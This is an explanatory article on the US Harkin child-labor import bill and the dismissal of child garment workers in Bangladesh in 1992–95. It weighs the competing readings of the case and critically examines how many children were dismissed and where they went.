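# Unintended consequences of boycotts and bans against child labor in export industries

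## The US bill and the dismissal of child workers in Bangladesh

In August 1992 Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, introduced a bill to ban imports of goods made by children. Bangladesh's clothing factories sold most of their output to American buyers, and employers there began to dismiss child workers even though Congress never passed the bill. Over the next two years they dismissed tens of thousands. Researchers who later traced some of these children found a number of them doing more dangerous work than garment-making. The case became the standard example of a well-meant trade measure that hurts the people it is intended to protect, but economists, aid agencies and campaigners have argued ever since about how well it fits that description.

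Harkin proposed an import ban, a law that bars goods made in a specified way from entering a country. Campaigners often pair such bans with boycotts, in which consumers or companies organize to stop buying certain goods. Both directly affect only the export sector, the firms that make goods for sale abroad.

### Child labor and other work by children

Child labor means work by children below the legal minimum age, or work that harms their health, development or schooling. Plenty of the work children do fits neither description. *The State of the World's Children 1997* (Bellamy, 1997), the annual report of the UN children's fund, UNICEF, placed children's work on a continuum. A newspaper round for an hour or two before school is near the harmless end. Prostitution and bonded labor (working off a parent's or grandparent's debt) are at the other end. Much work falls in between, and UNICEF judges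 whether it is harmful by the child's age and hours, the pay, the physical and mental strain, and whether the child can still go to school.

Labor inspectors can't easily measure harm to a child's development, so laws mostly set age limits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *By the Sweat and Toil of Children* (1994), a report to Congress, took its standard from a 1973 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor. That convention sets the minimum working age at the end of compulsory schooling, and no lower than 15, though poorer countries may set it at 14 and allow light work from 12. In June 1999 the ILO adopted another convention to protect everyone under 18 from the "worst forms" of child labor. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), covers slavery, prostitution, the drug trade and any work likely to harm a child's health, safety or morals.

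The two kinds of test can give opposite results. A 14-year-old who folds shirts for a few hours after school fails the general age test but probably passes the harm test. The reverse is true of a 16-year-old who works at a glass furnace.

Counts of child labor are unreliable. An ILO survey in the mid-1990s counted 73 million employed children aged 10 to 14, but many governments did not respond and the survey left out domestic work. Projections from surveys in a handful of countries gave about 250 million working children. In their latest joint estimates, published in June 2025, the ILO and UNICEF put 138 million children aged 5 to 17 in child labor in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work, down from an estimated 160 million in 2020. The 250 million figure from the 1990s is not comparable with the 2024 figure because it included many children whose work would not count as child labor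 under the newer definitions.

For a trade measure, the more important number is the share of these children who make goods for export. Bellamy put it at "probably less than 5 per cent". The U.S. Department of Labor had used nearly the same words three years earlier, so the two figures appear to be a single estimate. The Department also limited its estimate to manufacturing and mining, which leaves out children who pick coffee or tap rubber for foreign markets, and it called child labor statistics "fragmentary and suspect". The 5 percent figure is best read as an informed guess at the order of magnitude.

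Estimates suggest that garment factories employed roughly 2 percent of Bangladesh's working children in the early 1990s. *The Child Labor Deterrence Act* (Kelleher 1994), a law-journal analysis of Harkin's bill, cited an official US estimate of 3 million working children in the country. UNICEF estimated that between 50,000 and 75,000 children under 14 worked in the garment factories in 1992. A 1995 study found children in more than 300 kinds of urban jobs outside the export sector, including housework, brick-making, stone-breaking and rag-picking, and it did not cover farms. Much of the work outside the export sector is informal and takes place in unregistered workshops, street trades, households and family farms that labor inspectors rarely reach.

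### How outside pressure reaches an employer

Inspectors enforce a minimum-age law by visiting workplaces and having owners fined if they find children working there. An owner's expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of a visit. Such a law can cover backstreet workshops as well as export factories, but its effect depends on how inspectors enforce it.

Customs officers can't tell from a shirt whether a child helped make it, so Harkin's bill relied on a cruder rule. Officials would name a whole industry in a particular country, and each importer would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to avoid goods made by children. Importers would pass that demand on to factories in their contracts. Because the rule applied to whole industries, child labor in one factory would endanger the orders of all the others, including those that employed no children. This would give an employers'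 association a strong reason to police its own members.

A boycott doesn't require government action. It threatens a retailer's reputation, and the retailer can protect itself by dropping a supplier or demanding that the supplier dismiss its child workers. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1997), Harkin told the Senate that he knew of no importer or department store that would want its image "tainted" by child labor.

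In all three cases, the employer has to make sure that nobody finds a child on the premises. The employer can do this at once by dismissing the children, or by keeping them on and hiding them from inspectors or buyers. What happens to a child after dismissal has no consequences for the employer unless the rule provides for them.

### The garment factories before 1992

Bangladesh was extremely dependent on selling clothing to the United States. Clothing made up close to 60 percent of the country's exports in the fiscal year 1991–92, according to trade figures from the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the employers' body. The industry employed over a million people, mostly women. Bellamy reported that 60 percent of its products, worth some $900 million, went to the United States in 1994.

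Most of the children were girls. A survey of the factories after July 1995, when many children had already left, found that 40 percent of those remaining were between 10 and 12 years old and that half had no education. UNICEF interviewed some of the child workers during this period. Taslima, 13, had worked in a garment factory since she was nine and wanted to spend her mornings in school and her afternoons at work. Shilpi, 14, was a "helper" who folded the shirts that the machine operators produced, for 400 taka a month, or around $10. She told the interviewer that earning a living had to come before study.

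Shilpi's wage was typical. The Asian-American Free Labor Institute (AAFLI), an arm of the US union federation AFL-CIO, studied 143 factories in Bangladesh and reported monthly pay of 300 to 500 taka, about $8 to $13. Sewing machine operators and ironers got 750 to 1,800 taka. Children gave similar figures, from 250 to 700 taka, to a visiting official from the U.S. Department of Labor, which also cited the AAFLI study.

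They also told the official that wages came two to four weeks late, as they did for adults, and that factories rarely paid extra for overtime. Supervisors docked a day's pay for talking at work. Some factories kept children as "apprentices" for months without the time card needed to collect wages, and deducted pay when the electricity failed. According to the Department, factories preferred girls under 15 because they accepted less money, seldom had husbands or children, and caused no labor trouble.

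This was bad, but the alternatives could be worse. Shujon, an eight-year-old whom UNICEF also interviewed, collected plastic bags and scrap paper in Dhaka with a brother and sold them for 5 to 10 taka a bagful. Their mother earned 100 taka a month as a domestic servant. She may also have received food, and one family is weak evidence, but a child helper in a garment factory earned four times her cash wage.

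Almost all employment of children under 14 in these factories was already illegal. The U.S. Department of Labor found that Bangladesh's laws could be read as setting a minimum working age anywhere from 12 to 16, but the rule for factories was fairly clear. The Factories Act of 1965 barred children under 14 and limited older children to five hours a day, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. In its overview of Asia, the Department described crowded garment factories with locked doors where children worked for 14 hours.

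The maximum fine for breaking the Act was 1,000 taka, about $26 at the exchange rate of the time, or two to three months' pay for one child helper. The fine was largely theoretical. The inspectorate lacked staff and money, and when the Department's official asked the Labor Ministry about garment factory inspections, prosecutions or convictions, the ministry could supply no information.

Schools did little to keep children from working. The law required attendance through the fifth grade, except for girls in rural areas, and the government planned to enforce this in half the country by 1995 and everywhere by 2000. Tuition was free, but families had to pay for uniforms, books and supplies.

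### What the bill would have prohibited

Harkin first introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act on 5 August 1992, as S. 3133. The *Child Labor Deterrence Act* entry in GovInfo's Congressional Record index also lists a newspaper article that entered the record that day, about boys bound to looms in India.

The version of the bill that most alarmed Bangladesh came on 18 March 1993. Under the U.S. Senate's *Child Labor Deterrence Act of 1993* (1993), the Secretary of Labor would have had 180 days from enactment to begin reviewing foreign industries that used child labor in exports and regularly sold the products to the United States. Anyone could have petitioned to add an industry, and the Secretary would have had 90 days to decide whether to pursue the petition. Once the Secretary named an industry in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, the Treasury would have had to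 bar all of that industry's manufactured goods. The main exception was for goods with a certificate showing that the importer had taken reasonable steps to ensure that no child had made them. The importer's evidence would have had to include a purchase contract with a clause against child labor.

The penalties applied to anyone who tried to import the goods. A violation carried a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and for an intentional violation, a court could add a fine of $10,000 to $35,000, a year in prison, or both. Foreign factory owners faced no US fine, but they risked losing their customers.

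The bill defined a child as anyone under 15. Goods counted as products of child labor if a child had worked on any part of them for pay or keep, in conditions close to servitude, or in conditions that posed serious health hazards. Harkin later described the 1992 bill, in a speech published by GovInfo, as a ban on goods made by "abusive and exploitative child labor". The 1993 text was much broader, since ordinary paid work by a 14-year-old in a clean, safe factory would have qualified. A girl of Shilpi's age could lawfully work five hours a day under the Bangladeshi Factories Act, but the shirts she folded would still have been products of child labor under the bill.

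The bill was narrow in other ways. Kelleher pointed out that it did not cover farm work and mostly did not cover children working for their own families, which in many developing countries accounts for the majority of working children. The 1993 text also provided no money for schools or for the children who would lose their jobs. Its stated purpose was to curtail the work of children under 15 "in the production of goods for export", and one of its findings was that imports made by children should not put the jobs of adult US workers at risk.

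George Brown, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House that applied only where an industry was breaking its own country's child labor laws. Kelleher thought this could perversely punish countries that had passed such laws while sparing those that had not.

The 1993 bill had nine co-sponsors on its first day, including the Republican Charles Grassley, and later had fourteen. It went to the Senate Finance Committee, where it was still pending when Kelleher wrote. It also faced a serious legal obstacle, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade, prohibited import bans with few exceptions. In 1991 a GATT panel had ruled against the United States for banning Mexican tuna because it was caught with nets that killed dolphins. The panel reasoned that the fishing method did not make the tuna a different product, and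 this reasoning would also apply to a shirt sewn by a child. Kelleher concluded that Harkin's ban would break the same rules.

Harkin kept reintroducing the bill. The *Child Labor Deterrence Act of 1995* (U.S. Senate, 1995) is dated 6 April 1995. When he introduced the fourth version on 25 February 1997, he told the Senate that he would keep introducing the bill until it became law. *1992* (Maki, 2010), a timeline entry for the Child Labor Coalition, a US campaign group, lists one more attempt in 1999.

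The 1997 text, which the Congressional Record prints in full, seems to reflect lessons learned since the earlier version. It lowered the age limit to 14 for countries whose own laws set it there, and it let officials name an industry only if that industry was also breaking national child labor law. Independent organizations would inspect factories and label their goods. The new text dropped the finding about American jobs and added one that attributed child labor to poverty and adult unemployment. It also included $10 million a year for five years for the ILO's program against child labor.

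### From the first warning to the 1995 memorandum

In the autumn of 1992, the US embassy in Dhaka warned the garment industry about the bill, and the BGMEA issued a letter about it. On 22 December, the American network NBC broadcast a *Dateline* program about the retail chain Wal-Mart, with footage of children working in a Bangladeshi factory that made clothes for the company. Exporters now worried that Congress might close the market by law, and that American retailers might stop buying from them even before it did.

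The reaction came about a week later. The U.S. Department of Labor's collection of press reports includes three from Dhaka newspapers of 31 December 1992. One reported that the BGMEA had warned its members of "dire consequences" if they employed children, another that the association was working with AAFLI on the problem, and the third that 50,000 child workers might lose their jobs.

Bellamy wrote that after the bill was first introduced in 1992, some factories began laying children off or hiding them from American buyers. A larger wave of dismissals followed the bill's reintroduction in March 1993. UNICEF estimated that employers dismissed 50,000 children, though other accounts dispute that number. Follow-up visits by UNICEF, the ILO and local organizations found some of the dismissed children crushing stone, hustling on the streets or in prostitution. Several mothers had left their own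 jobs to look after children who were now at home.

All of this happened while the bill was still in committee, and it never led to a blocked shipment or a fine. According to UNICEF, the "mere threat" had panicked the industry. The Department of Labor likewise attributed the bill's impact in Bangladesh to the threat of a ban on an industry that produced entirely for export.

The bill's effect is hard to separate from that of the NBC program and any private demands from American buyers, since all three pressed factories in the same direction within a few months of each other. But the program and the buyers' demands were threats too. Replacing a child helper with an adult cost a factory a few dollars a month, while the American market was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the industry, so even a small chance that the bill would pass was reason enough to dismiss the children. In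 the 1997 speech, Harkin said of manufacturers who used child labor, "They are forewarned," which shows that he regarded the warning as part of the measure.

English-language publications in Dhaka, where the factories were, printed warnings about the bill in 1993, so Bellamy was too generous in writing that nobody had anticipated the consequences for the children. In January, *The Morning Sun* called the approach inhuman in a headline. In September, with the bill still in committee, Nur Khan Liton argued in the *Dhaka Courier* that Harkin's law would do working children in Bangladesh more harm than good.

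In 1994 the industry's public statements about child labor were inconsistent. The U.S. Department of Labor held a hearing on child labor in Washington on 12 April, and the government of Bangladesh submitted a statement. The next day Reuters reported that, according to the BGMEA, there was "at the moment" no child labor in its members' factories. On 5 May the association's president, Redwan Ahmed, announced plans for seven clinics and seven training centers for garment workers. On 4 July the association promised to eliminate child labor from all garment factories by 31 October, although it had said in April that its members' factories had none. It opened one small school and clinic in Dhaka the same day. This was the only one of the recently proposed programs that had started when the Department of Labor finished its report on 15 July.

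The Department wrote in its report that child labor would probably continue without "strong international pressure and corresponding international assistance". At the time, Bangladesh had been under pressure for nearly two years, and the assistance consisted of one school. As far as the Department could judge, most advocates for children's rights wanted to abolish the most abusive work first and regulate the rest, and feared that driving children out of one sector would push them into another.

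The October deadline therefore threatened a second round of mass dismissals, with almost nowhere for the children to go. UNICEF and the ILO were in talks with the BGMEA about schooling, and the association postponed the layoffs as the deadline approached. The talks continued through the winter. Harkin introduced the bill for the third time in April 1995. In May the BGMEA's members voted down a draft agreement, and the Child Labor Coalition in the United States responded by calling for a boycott of Bangladeshi clothing.

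Two months later, in July 1995, the BGMEA signed a memorandum with the Bangladesh offices of UNICEF and the ILO to move the remaining children under 14 out of the factories and into schools, with a monthly stipend. Under the memorandum, factory owners were not to dismiss any more children until surveyors had counted them and school places were ready. By UNICEF's estimate, about three quarters of the children in the industry had already lost their jobs.

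## Three readings of what happened in Bangladesh

Most people who write about the case agree that an American bill and a threatened boycott frightened Bangladesh's garment exporters into dismissing children. They disagree about who was responsible and what would have worked better. Critics of the bill cite Bangladesh as proof that outside pressure harms poor children. Defenders of pressure blame the factory owners and argue that nothing else would have made them act. UNICEF and the charity Save the Children favored a more gradual approach, in which children would keep their jobs until schools or other support were ready for them.

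### The argument that pressure hurt the children

The critics start with the children's need to work. The Bangladeshi economist Debapriya Bhattacharya (1996) wrote in *International Trade, Social Labelling and Developing Countries* that children "work because they have to". Bhattacharya cited a 1991 survey in which 13.2 percent of workers in the sampled garment factories were between 10 and 14. Two thirds of these children had come from the countryside, and most had an older relative in the same factory. Many had dropped out of school, which Bhattacharya took as a sign that their parents could not afford to keep them there.

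The Bangladeshi activist Shahidul Alam interviewed some of the children for *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!* and changed their names. Moyna, a ten-year-old orphan, had supported herself and her grandmother until she lost her factory job. Sabeena, who was almost 14 and big for her age, still had her job. Her father was ill, and the 2,200 taka ($52) she earned each month with overtime made her the family's main breadwinner. She studied with a private tutor at around eleven at night, usually by candlelight.

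The next premise is that these children could not easily find better work. According to Bhattacharya, even the lowest-paid factory jobs brought in much more cash than children could earn elsewhere in Bangladesh. Alam reported that middle-class households complained of a shortage of servants because working-class women and children preferred the factories, partly for the money and partly for self-respect.

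Economists make the same point in general terms. A family that freely chooses a job for a child presumably thinks the job is better than the alternatives, so a ban that only removes the job can't help that family. Benjamin Powell, in *In Defense of "Sweatshops"*, concludes that reforms must not jeopardize sweatshop workers' existing jobs.

This reasoning is stronger for families than for children. Alam found that children generally handed their wages to their parents, who ran the household. A family can gain from a job that harms a girl's health or schooling, so the family's choice doesn't show which outcome is better for her. The Carnegie Council's *The False Dilemma of the Sweatshop* also challenges the premise, by comparing modern defenses of sweatshops with an earlier writer's case against "misguided" child-labor abolitionists. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it is little evidence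 of what else a girl in Dhaka could have done in 1993.

The last premise is that the dismissed children ended up worse off. Bellamy called the bill's aim "laudable" and the outcome "a classic case of good motives gone wrong". Economists later brought the story to a much wider audience. Paul Krugman used it in an April 2001 *New York Times* column to accuse the anti-globalization movement of hurting the people it claimed to champion.

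The story also became more extreme as people retold it. Bellamy had written that "some" of the children whom researchers traced were in more hazardous work or prostitution. Krugman, citing the charity Oxfam, wrote that "a significant number" had been forced into prostitution. Powell, also citing Oxfam, wrote "a large number", and said that a single factory had laid off 50,000 children, which was UNICEF's estimate for the whole industry. These discrepancies are a good reason to check what the original follow-up visits found, though they don't refute the critics.

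The underlying argument has outlasted the bill. Asadullah and Wahhaj (2017) wrote in *Mending Bangladesh's Garment Industry* that the industry's reliance on child labor seemed to be growing again and that this "may not be a bad thing".

### Was the bill protectionism?

Many critics also think that Harkin really wanted to protect American jobs. The economist Steven Landsburg, on the blog The Big Questions (2010), called the bill protectionist and Harkin "union-backed", and wrote that he didn't care about girls like Moyna. Moyna's own explanation was that Americans despised the poor. She asked Alam, "They loathe us, don't they?"

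Employers in Bangladesh accused the American campaign of protectionism, and so did others. Bhattacharya reported that local trade unions and human rights groups admitted there were children in the factories but called the campaign an "international conspiracy of the protectionist lobbies". Some government ministers and some staff of Oxfam and Save the Children held similar views. In January 1995, labor ministers from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, declared any link between trade and labor standards "totally unacceptable".

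Bhattacharya gave several reasons for suspicion:

- The bill ignored the sectors where most children worked, often in worse conditions than in the export factories.
- It said in so many words that imports made by children should not endanger adult jobs in rich countries.
- Rich countries had themselves relied on harsh forms of labor when they were industrializing.
- The campaigners had picked out child labor and neglected safety, minimum wages and trade union rights.

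A senior ILO official was more specific, telling Alam that the original bill was "primarily to protect US trade interests", and that after objections its sponsors toned down the trade side and gave it "a humanitarian look" before reintroducing it in 1993. They can't have toned down the trade side very much, because the 1993 text still contained the finding about American jobs.

The critics can also cite Harkin's speeches. In a September 1997 speech published by GovInfo, he asked how an American worker could compete with a child who worked 14 hours a day "for 14 cents". In another speech, also on GovInfo, he described a girl working in a field and said, "My farmers cannot compete with this slave."

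In the September speech, Harkin conceded that the vast majority of child laborers worked outside the export sector, but called exports "an area where we have leverage". This argument is reasonable but limited. The US Congress can close the American market to a shirt factory in Dhaka, but it has no comparable power over a brick kiln that sells to local builders. Harkin also rejected the complaint that the West was imposing its own values, because the minimum age came from an ILO convention and nearly every country had a similar law.

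AAFLI, the American labor institute that campaigned in Bangladesh, replied in a May 1995 press release, cited by Bhattacharya, that the garment factories typically paid adults $22.50 a month and children $12.50. It argued that if Americans stopped buying from Bangladesh, the orders would go to India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka or Vietnam, and none of the jobs would return to the United States.

The numbers in Bhattacharya's own article support AAFLI. If children made up 13 percent of the workforce and factories had replaced all of them with adults at AAFLI's wages, the wage bill would have risen by about 6 percent. Labor was only about 12 percent of the cost of a garment, so each garment would have cost less than 1 percent more to make. That increase would have saved hardly any American jobs, because garment workers cost an average of $16 an hour in the United States and $0.20 in Bangladesh.

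This calculation assumes that factories would have replaced the children and kept exporting. A ban that shut out whole industries in several poor countries at once would have protected American producers more, and the bill's wording allowed such a ban.

Pharis Harvey of the International Labor Rights Fund, a Washington campaign group, called the charge of disguised protectionism "baseless". He pointed out that the group was seeking trade sanctions over hand-knotted carpets, which no American industry makes. This shows that campaigners would press for sanctions even where no American jobs were at stake. But it doesn't rule out protectionism as a motive for the Harkin Bill, which also covered clothing, and the United States did have clothing workers to protect.

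The bill's text and Harkin's speeches make it hard to deny that competition was one motive. Whether it was the main one is less clear, and Bhattacharya admitted that the charge was "very difficult to prove". Knowing the main motive would not settle how the bill affected the children, because a bill with either a protectionist or a purely humanitarian motive could have helped them or put them on the street.

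### The argument that pressure was necessary

Defenders of pressure point out that most of these children were working illegally before anyone in Washington took an interest. Owners broke the law because it was profitable, and Alam found that children accepted 500 taka a month when the legal minimum for a helper was 930. The manager of Sabeena's factory said that ten- to twelve-year-olds were the best workers because they were obedient and easier to control.

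Nothing inside Bangladesh was stopping this. According to Bhattacharya, the government and the factory owners first responded to the bill by denying that the factories employed children or playing down the number. In a policy brief for Foreign Policy in Focus, the campaigner Terry Collingsworth described the same sequence across export industries, which began with "aggressive denial", moved to accusations of protectionism, and led to action once businesses saw that they might lose the American market. Collingsworth wrote that before Harkin introduced the bill in 1992, there had been debate about child labor but little concrete action.

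Collingsworth's other example was RUGMARK, an Indian scheme that inspects carpet workshops, labels carpets made without child labor and sends the children it finds to school. The scheme languished until a group of Indian exporters, worried about their American sales, joined it. Collingsworth thought it "either naive or cynical" to rely on voluntary codes of conduct, because they leave companies that have profited from child labor to police themselves.

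Defenders of pressure were also skeptical of rewards. In 1999 two senators proposed giving countries better access to the American market if they ratified the ILO's minimum-age convention. One of them was Charles Grassley, who had co-sponsored the Harkin Bill six years earlier. The International Labor Rights Fund's *New Senate Bill on Child Labor is Problematic* (1999) concluded that the plan was unlikely to help children.

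These campaigners also respond to the critics' point that poor families need the income. Collingsworth accepted that poverty sends children to work, but argued that working instead of going to school condemns them to stay poor. Harkin argued similarly when introducing the 1997 bill, saying in the text on GovInfo that countries need not wait until they had eradicated poverty, and that the way to develop was to eliminate child labor and spend more on primary schools. The bill also stated that employing children deprived millions of adults of work. If that is right, a family that loses a child's wage might gain a better one for a parent, although the job could go to an adult in another family.

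The other half of the argument is that the factory owners bear blame for dismissing children without support. The bill did not require this, and the owners knew they had another option. The BGMEA was already working with AAFLI on the problem at the end of 1992. In September 1993, as Bhattacharya recorded, the association announced that it would set up schools for child workers with the ILO, UNICEF and the Labor Ministry, but ten months later it had opened only one. When its members voted down the draft agreement of May 1995, their main objection was to a clause letting non-governmental organizations inspect their factories.

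The owners could have afforded to do more. The stipend in the final agreement was 300 taka a month, or about $7. Paying it to 50,000 children for a year would have cost about $4.2 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of the industry's $1.6 billion in exports in 1994–95. Schools and teachers would have cost extra, and it would have been hard to make hundreds of competing firms contribute. But the owners had an association that could bargain for them, and it eventually agreed to share the cost.

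Michael Nielsen, in a 2005 article on the case, also argued that the pressure was necessary and that critics had misplaced the blame. Even Bhattacharya, who distrusted the bill, wrote that the owners had "no qualms in getting rid of the child workers". In Bhattacharya's account, they sacked more than 40,000 children immediately after signing the memorandum, to limit how many they would have to help. Bellamy dates the mass dismissals to 1993. The timing matters for blame because, in Bhattacharya's version, schooling was already on offer when the owners dismissed these children.

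However, the campaigners share some of the blame. The 1993 bill gave the owners no reason to find the children somewhere to go, and writers in Dhaka warned at the time that the children would suffer. Bhattacharya accused some foreign campaigners of pressing on with a boycott in a "stubborn self-righteous" spirit while paying little attention to its economic consequences. In the September 1997 speech, Harkin listed the memorandum among the signs of progress and didn't mention the dismissals that had led to it.

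Fairly convincing evidence supports this view's claim that the owners would not have acted without a threat to their sales. The evidence that the threat had to take the form it did is much less convincing.

### Alternatives before removal

The gradualists focus on that second point. Bellamy called sanctions "blunt instruments" whose long-term effects may be impossible to foresee. Bellamy proposed that anyone considering them should carry out a child-impact assessment, a study of how the measure would affect children, followed by constant monitoring for long-term effects. In this one-sentence proposal, Bellamy did not specify who would do the assessment or whether a bad result would block the sanction.

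UNICEF wanted the assessment "at the point of application", but the announcement of the Harkin Bill caused the harm, and the bill was never applied. To protect the children, someone would have had to assess the bill before Harkin introduced it, or at least before the US embassy in Dhaka warned the industry about it.

Save the Children went further than UNICEF. According to Bhattacharya, it argued that attempts to ban child labor in some industries would probably bring more hardship to many working children and their families, and it advocated a "gradualist approach". Bhattacharya also cited a 1988 review by Assefa Bequele and Jo Boyden for the view that laws against child labor should come with measures to raise family incomes and make schools better and more widely available. The World Bank had similarly said in 1995 that legislation could not deliver the desired results without incentives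 that favored education over work.

Bhattacharya's own version depends on a distinction between two kinds of labor standard. "Core" standards, such as the bans on forced labor and discrimination, are basic rights, and trade sanctions against countries that violate them may be justified. "Historical" standards, such as wages and benefits, rise as a country gets richer, so sanctions over them punish a country for being poor. A child in bonded labor clearly falls under the core standards, but the case of a 13-year-old who folds shirts because her father is ill is less clear. Bellamy made the related point that treating all work by children "as equally unacceptable" makes it harder to end the worst abuses.

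By 1997 the gradualists and the defenders of pressure had moved closer together. Harkin's bill of that year included support for schooling and rehabilitation among its purposes. Collingsworth urged the US government to pay for education so that working children would not "simply become victims of high-minded policy". The two sides still disagreed about the order of events. Gradualists want the school places first, but defenders of pressure can reply that in Bangladesh hardly anyone provided them until the boycott threat was serious. A threat with a long deadline and funding might satisfy both sides, but the 1993 bill did not require anyone to find a child a school place before the child was dismissed.

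Some critics doubt that even this would have been an improvement. A senior ILO worker told Alam that in the time a child spent at one of the new schools, a helper could have become a machine operator with better pay and some savings.

### Where the facts could decide

Much of the dispute depends on four questions that evidence can help answer, though it can't settle how to divide the blame between a senator and a factory owner.

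The most basic question is what happened to the children. The critics' case depends on many of them having ended up in worse work, and it would be much weaker if most had gone home, gone to school or found similar jobs. The number of children dismissed and the dates of the dismissals also matter, because they help show whether the owners were reacting to the bill or avoiding their obligations under the memorandum.

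A ban could also increase child labor overall. If families send children to work only because they can't live on what the adults earn, a cut in a child's wage could lead them to have the child work longer hours or to send a younger sibling out to work. But if child workers hold down adult wages, as Harkin's 1997 bill implied, removing them could raise adult wages and reduce child labor.

A ban may also move the harm out of view. The British magazine New Statesman reported that after the dismissals the children were "swiftly absorbed" by sectors that did not produce for export. Alam met a girl, Saleha, who had often hidden under tables or in a locked toilet when foreign buyers visited her factory. If children are commonly displaced or hidden in these ways, a factory with no visible children is poor evidence that a ban has worked.

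The last question is whether support changes the result. The gradualists assume that schools and stipends can make it safe to remove children from work. If they can't, the critics are right to be wary of removal in any form, except perhaps from the most dangerous jobs.

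## How many children were dismissed and where they went

The usual figure is that 50,000 children were dismissed. Nobody counted the children as they left, and the sources for the number mostly seem to repeat one another. There is even less evidence about where the children went. UNICEF, the ILO and local organizations traced some of them, but UNICEF's 1997 report describes the results in only a few sentences.

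### Where the figure of 50,000 came from

Alam quotes an October 1994 press release in which the garment employers blamed the Harkin Bill for the loss of 50,000 children's jobs. Someone at UNICEF told Alam that "the jobs went overnight", which supports the claim that the dismissals were sudden, but not the figure of 50,000.

The U.S. Department of Labor used the figure before the employers did. In July 1994 it told Congress that garment employers had dismissed an estimated 50,000 children in the fall of 1993, "approximately 75 percent of all children in the industry". It gave no source. Bellamy, published more than two years later, describes the dismissals in a nearly identical sentence. Bellamy cites the Department's report on another point, so UNICEF may have copied the sentence, or both organizations may have taken it from the same people in Dhaka. Either way, the two reports should count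 as one source.

The meaning of the 50,000 figure changed between 1992 and 1994. The Dhaka headline of 31 December 1992 warned that 50,000 children might lose their jobs. In May 1993, a press report quoted the UNICEF representative Rolf Carriere as saying that the industry employed some 50,000 children. By July 1994, the figure was being cited as the number of children employers had dismissed.

These statements don't fit together well. If the factories employed 50,000 children and dismissed three quarters of them, 37,500 lost their jobs. For 50,000 to be three quarters of the total, the factories must have employed about 67,000. That is within UNICEF's range of 50,000 to 75,000 for 1992, but three quarters of that range is 37,500 to about 56,000. Someone quite possibly turned a guess about how many children were at risk into an estimate of how many had lost their jobs.

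### How many children the factories employed

Estimates of the number of children in the industry varied far more than this. The table lists those the Department of Labor collected, alongside the 1995 survey by the BGMEA, UNICEF and the ILO, which the government helped with. Where the Department had only a percentage, the table shows that percentage of 700,000, the Department's figure for the number of garment workers.

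| Date | Who gave the figure | Children employed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | *The Daily Star*, Dhaka | 55,000 |
| May 1993 | Rolf Carriere, UNICEF | 50,000 |
| May 1994 | Bangladesh's foreign secretary | None |
| May 1994 | President of the BGMEA | 8,000–10,000 |
| May 1994 | A senior official for exports | 14,000–21,000 (2–3%) |
| 1994 | AAFLI | 25,000–30,000 |
| 1994 | US officials who visited factories | 35,000–140,000 (5–20%) |
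| 1994 | Farida Akhtar, director of the organization Srama Bikesh Kendra | 175,000 (one quarter) |
| June 1994 | International Confederation of Free Trade Unions | 140,000–280,000 (20–40%) |
| 1995 | Survey of BGMEA factories | 10,500 |

The two highest figures for 1994 exceed every UNICEF estimate for the period before the dismissals. If three quarters of the children had left in the fall of 1993, all the 1994 figures should be low.

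Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a child. *Child Labour in Bangladesh* (Khanam, 2006) cites a 1996 study that put children at about 20 percent of the industry's one million workers, without giving an age limit. That share is fairly plausible if it covers everyone under 18, but much less so if it covers only those under 14. Bangladesh also did not register births, so visitors had to judge ages by eye, and a malnourished girl of 15 can look 12.

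The people who gave the figures also had a stake in them. Employers could reassure American buyers by reporting that few children were still at work. By reporting many dismissals, they could show those buyers that the industry had acted and blame Harkin for the children's fate. The BGMEA's claim in April 1994 to employ no children and its claim in October to have dismissed 50,000 therefore served the same purpose. After the 1995 memorandum, the owners had another reason to report few children, because the association was helping to pay for those it registered.

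Almost every estimate came from an organization that had taken a side, and the few others were rough impressions. The union confederation published its percentages in the month it launched a campaign against child labor, when a high number was useful. UNICEF opposed a quick abolition of child labor and wanted schools for the dismissed children, and a large number of dismissals supported both positions. This does not show that anyone invented a figure.

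### Why the 1995 survey found so few

The survey is the best evidence on numbers because teams went to the factories and counted. According to Bellamy, they surveyed 1,821 factories and found children in half of them. New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry* reports visits to about 2,100 factories, with child labor in roughly 42.5 percent. Both accounts imply about 900 factories with children, with around a dozen children in each, so they probably describe the same survey but use different totals for the number of factories visited.

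If UNICEF's range for 1992 is right, between 40,000 and 65,000 fewer children worked in these factories three years later. Dismissals may not account for the whole difference, since there are several other possible explanations.

The survey certainly missed some children. New Tactics puts the BGMEA's membership at 2,500 factories. If the unsurveyed factories were like the rest, they would have added only 2,000 to 4,000 children. Concealment probably accounted for more of the missed children. Alam reports that few owners admitted to having children in their factories, so most of the children went unregistered at first. The survey also covered only BGMEA members. The Department of Labor described a growing number of subcontractors that often escaped notice and regulation, and AAFLI estimated that there were 25,000 to 30,000 child workers, most of them working for subcontractors. AAFLI's estimate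 and the survey's count could therefore both be roughly right.

Others grew too old to be counted. The Department reported that the average age of the child workers was just over 13. A girl who was 13 in 1992 was 16 by 1995 and no longer counted as a child worker, whether or not anyone had dismissed her. Normally younger children would have taken her place. If factories had stopped hiring children under 14 in early 1993, most of the children then at work would have been too old to count by the time the survey teams arrived. There is too much testimony about sudden dismissals for this to explain the whole fall in numbers, but we can't use the fall to work out how many children the factories dismissed.

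Some children may also have been dismissed from one factory and hired by another. The Department wrote that most of the dismissed children were thought to have found work in other garment factories, in small unregistered garment workshops or in other sectors. If so, there were more dismissals than children who left the industry.

Bhattacharya's claim that owners sacked more than 40,000 children just after signing the memorandum complicates the count. If 50,000 had already gone in 1993, the factories must once have employed at least 100,000. Bhattacharya cited a 1991 survey which found that 13.2 percent of workers were aged 10 to 14. In a workforce of 700,000, that would be about 92,000 children, including 14-year-olds, who could work legally. Two waves of dismissals that large are therefore just about possible. But it seems more likely that the two accounts describe the same children and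 date their departure differently, since 50,000 minus the 10,500 children in the later survey is roughly 40,000. Alam, too, treats the 10,547 children who were eventually registered as part of the 50,000.

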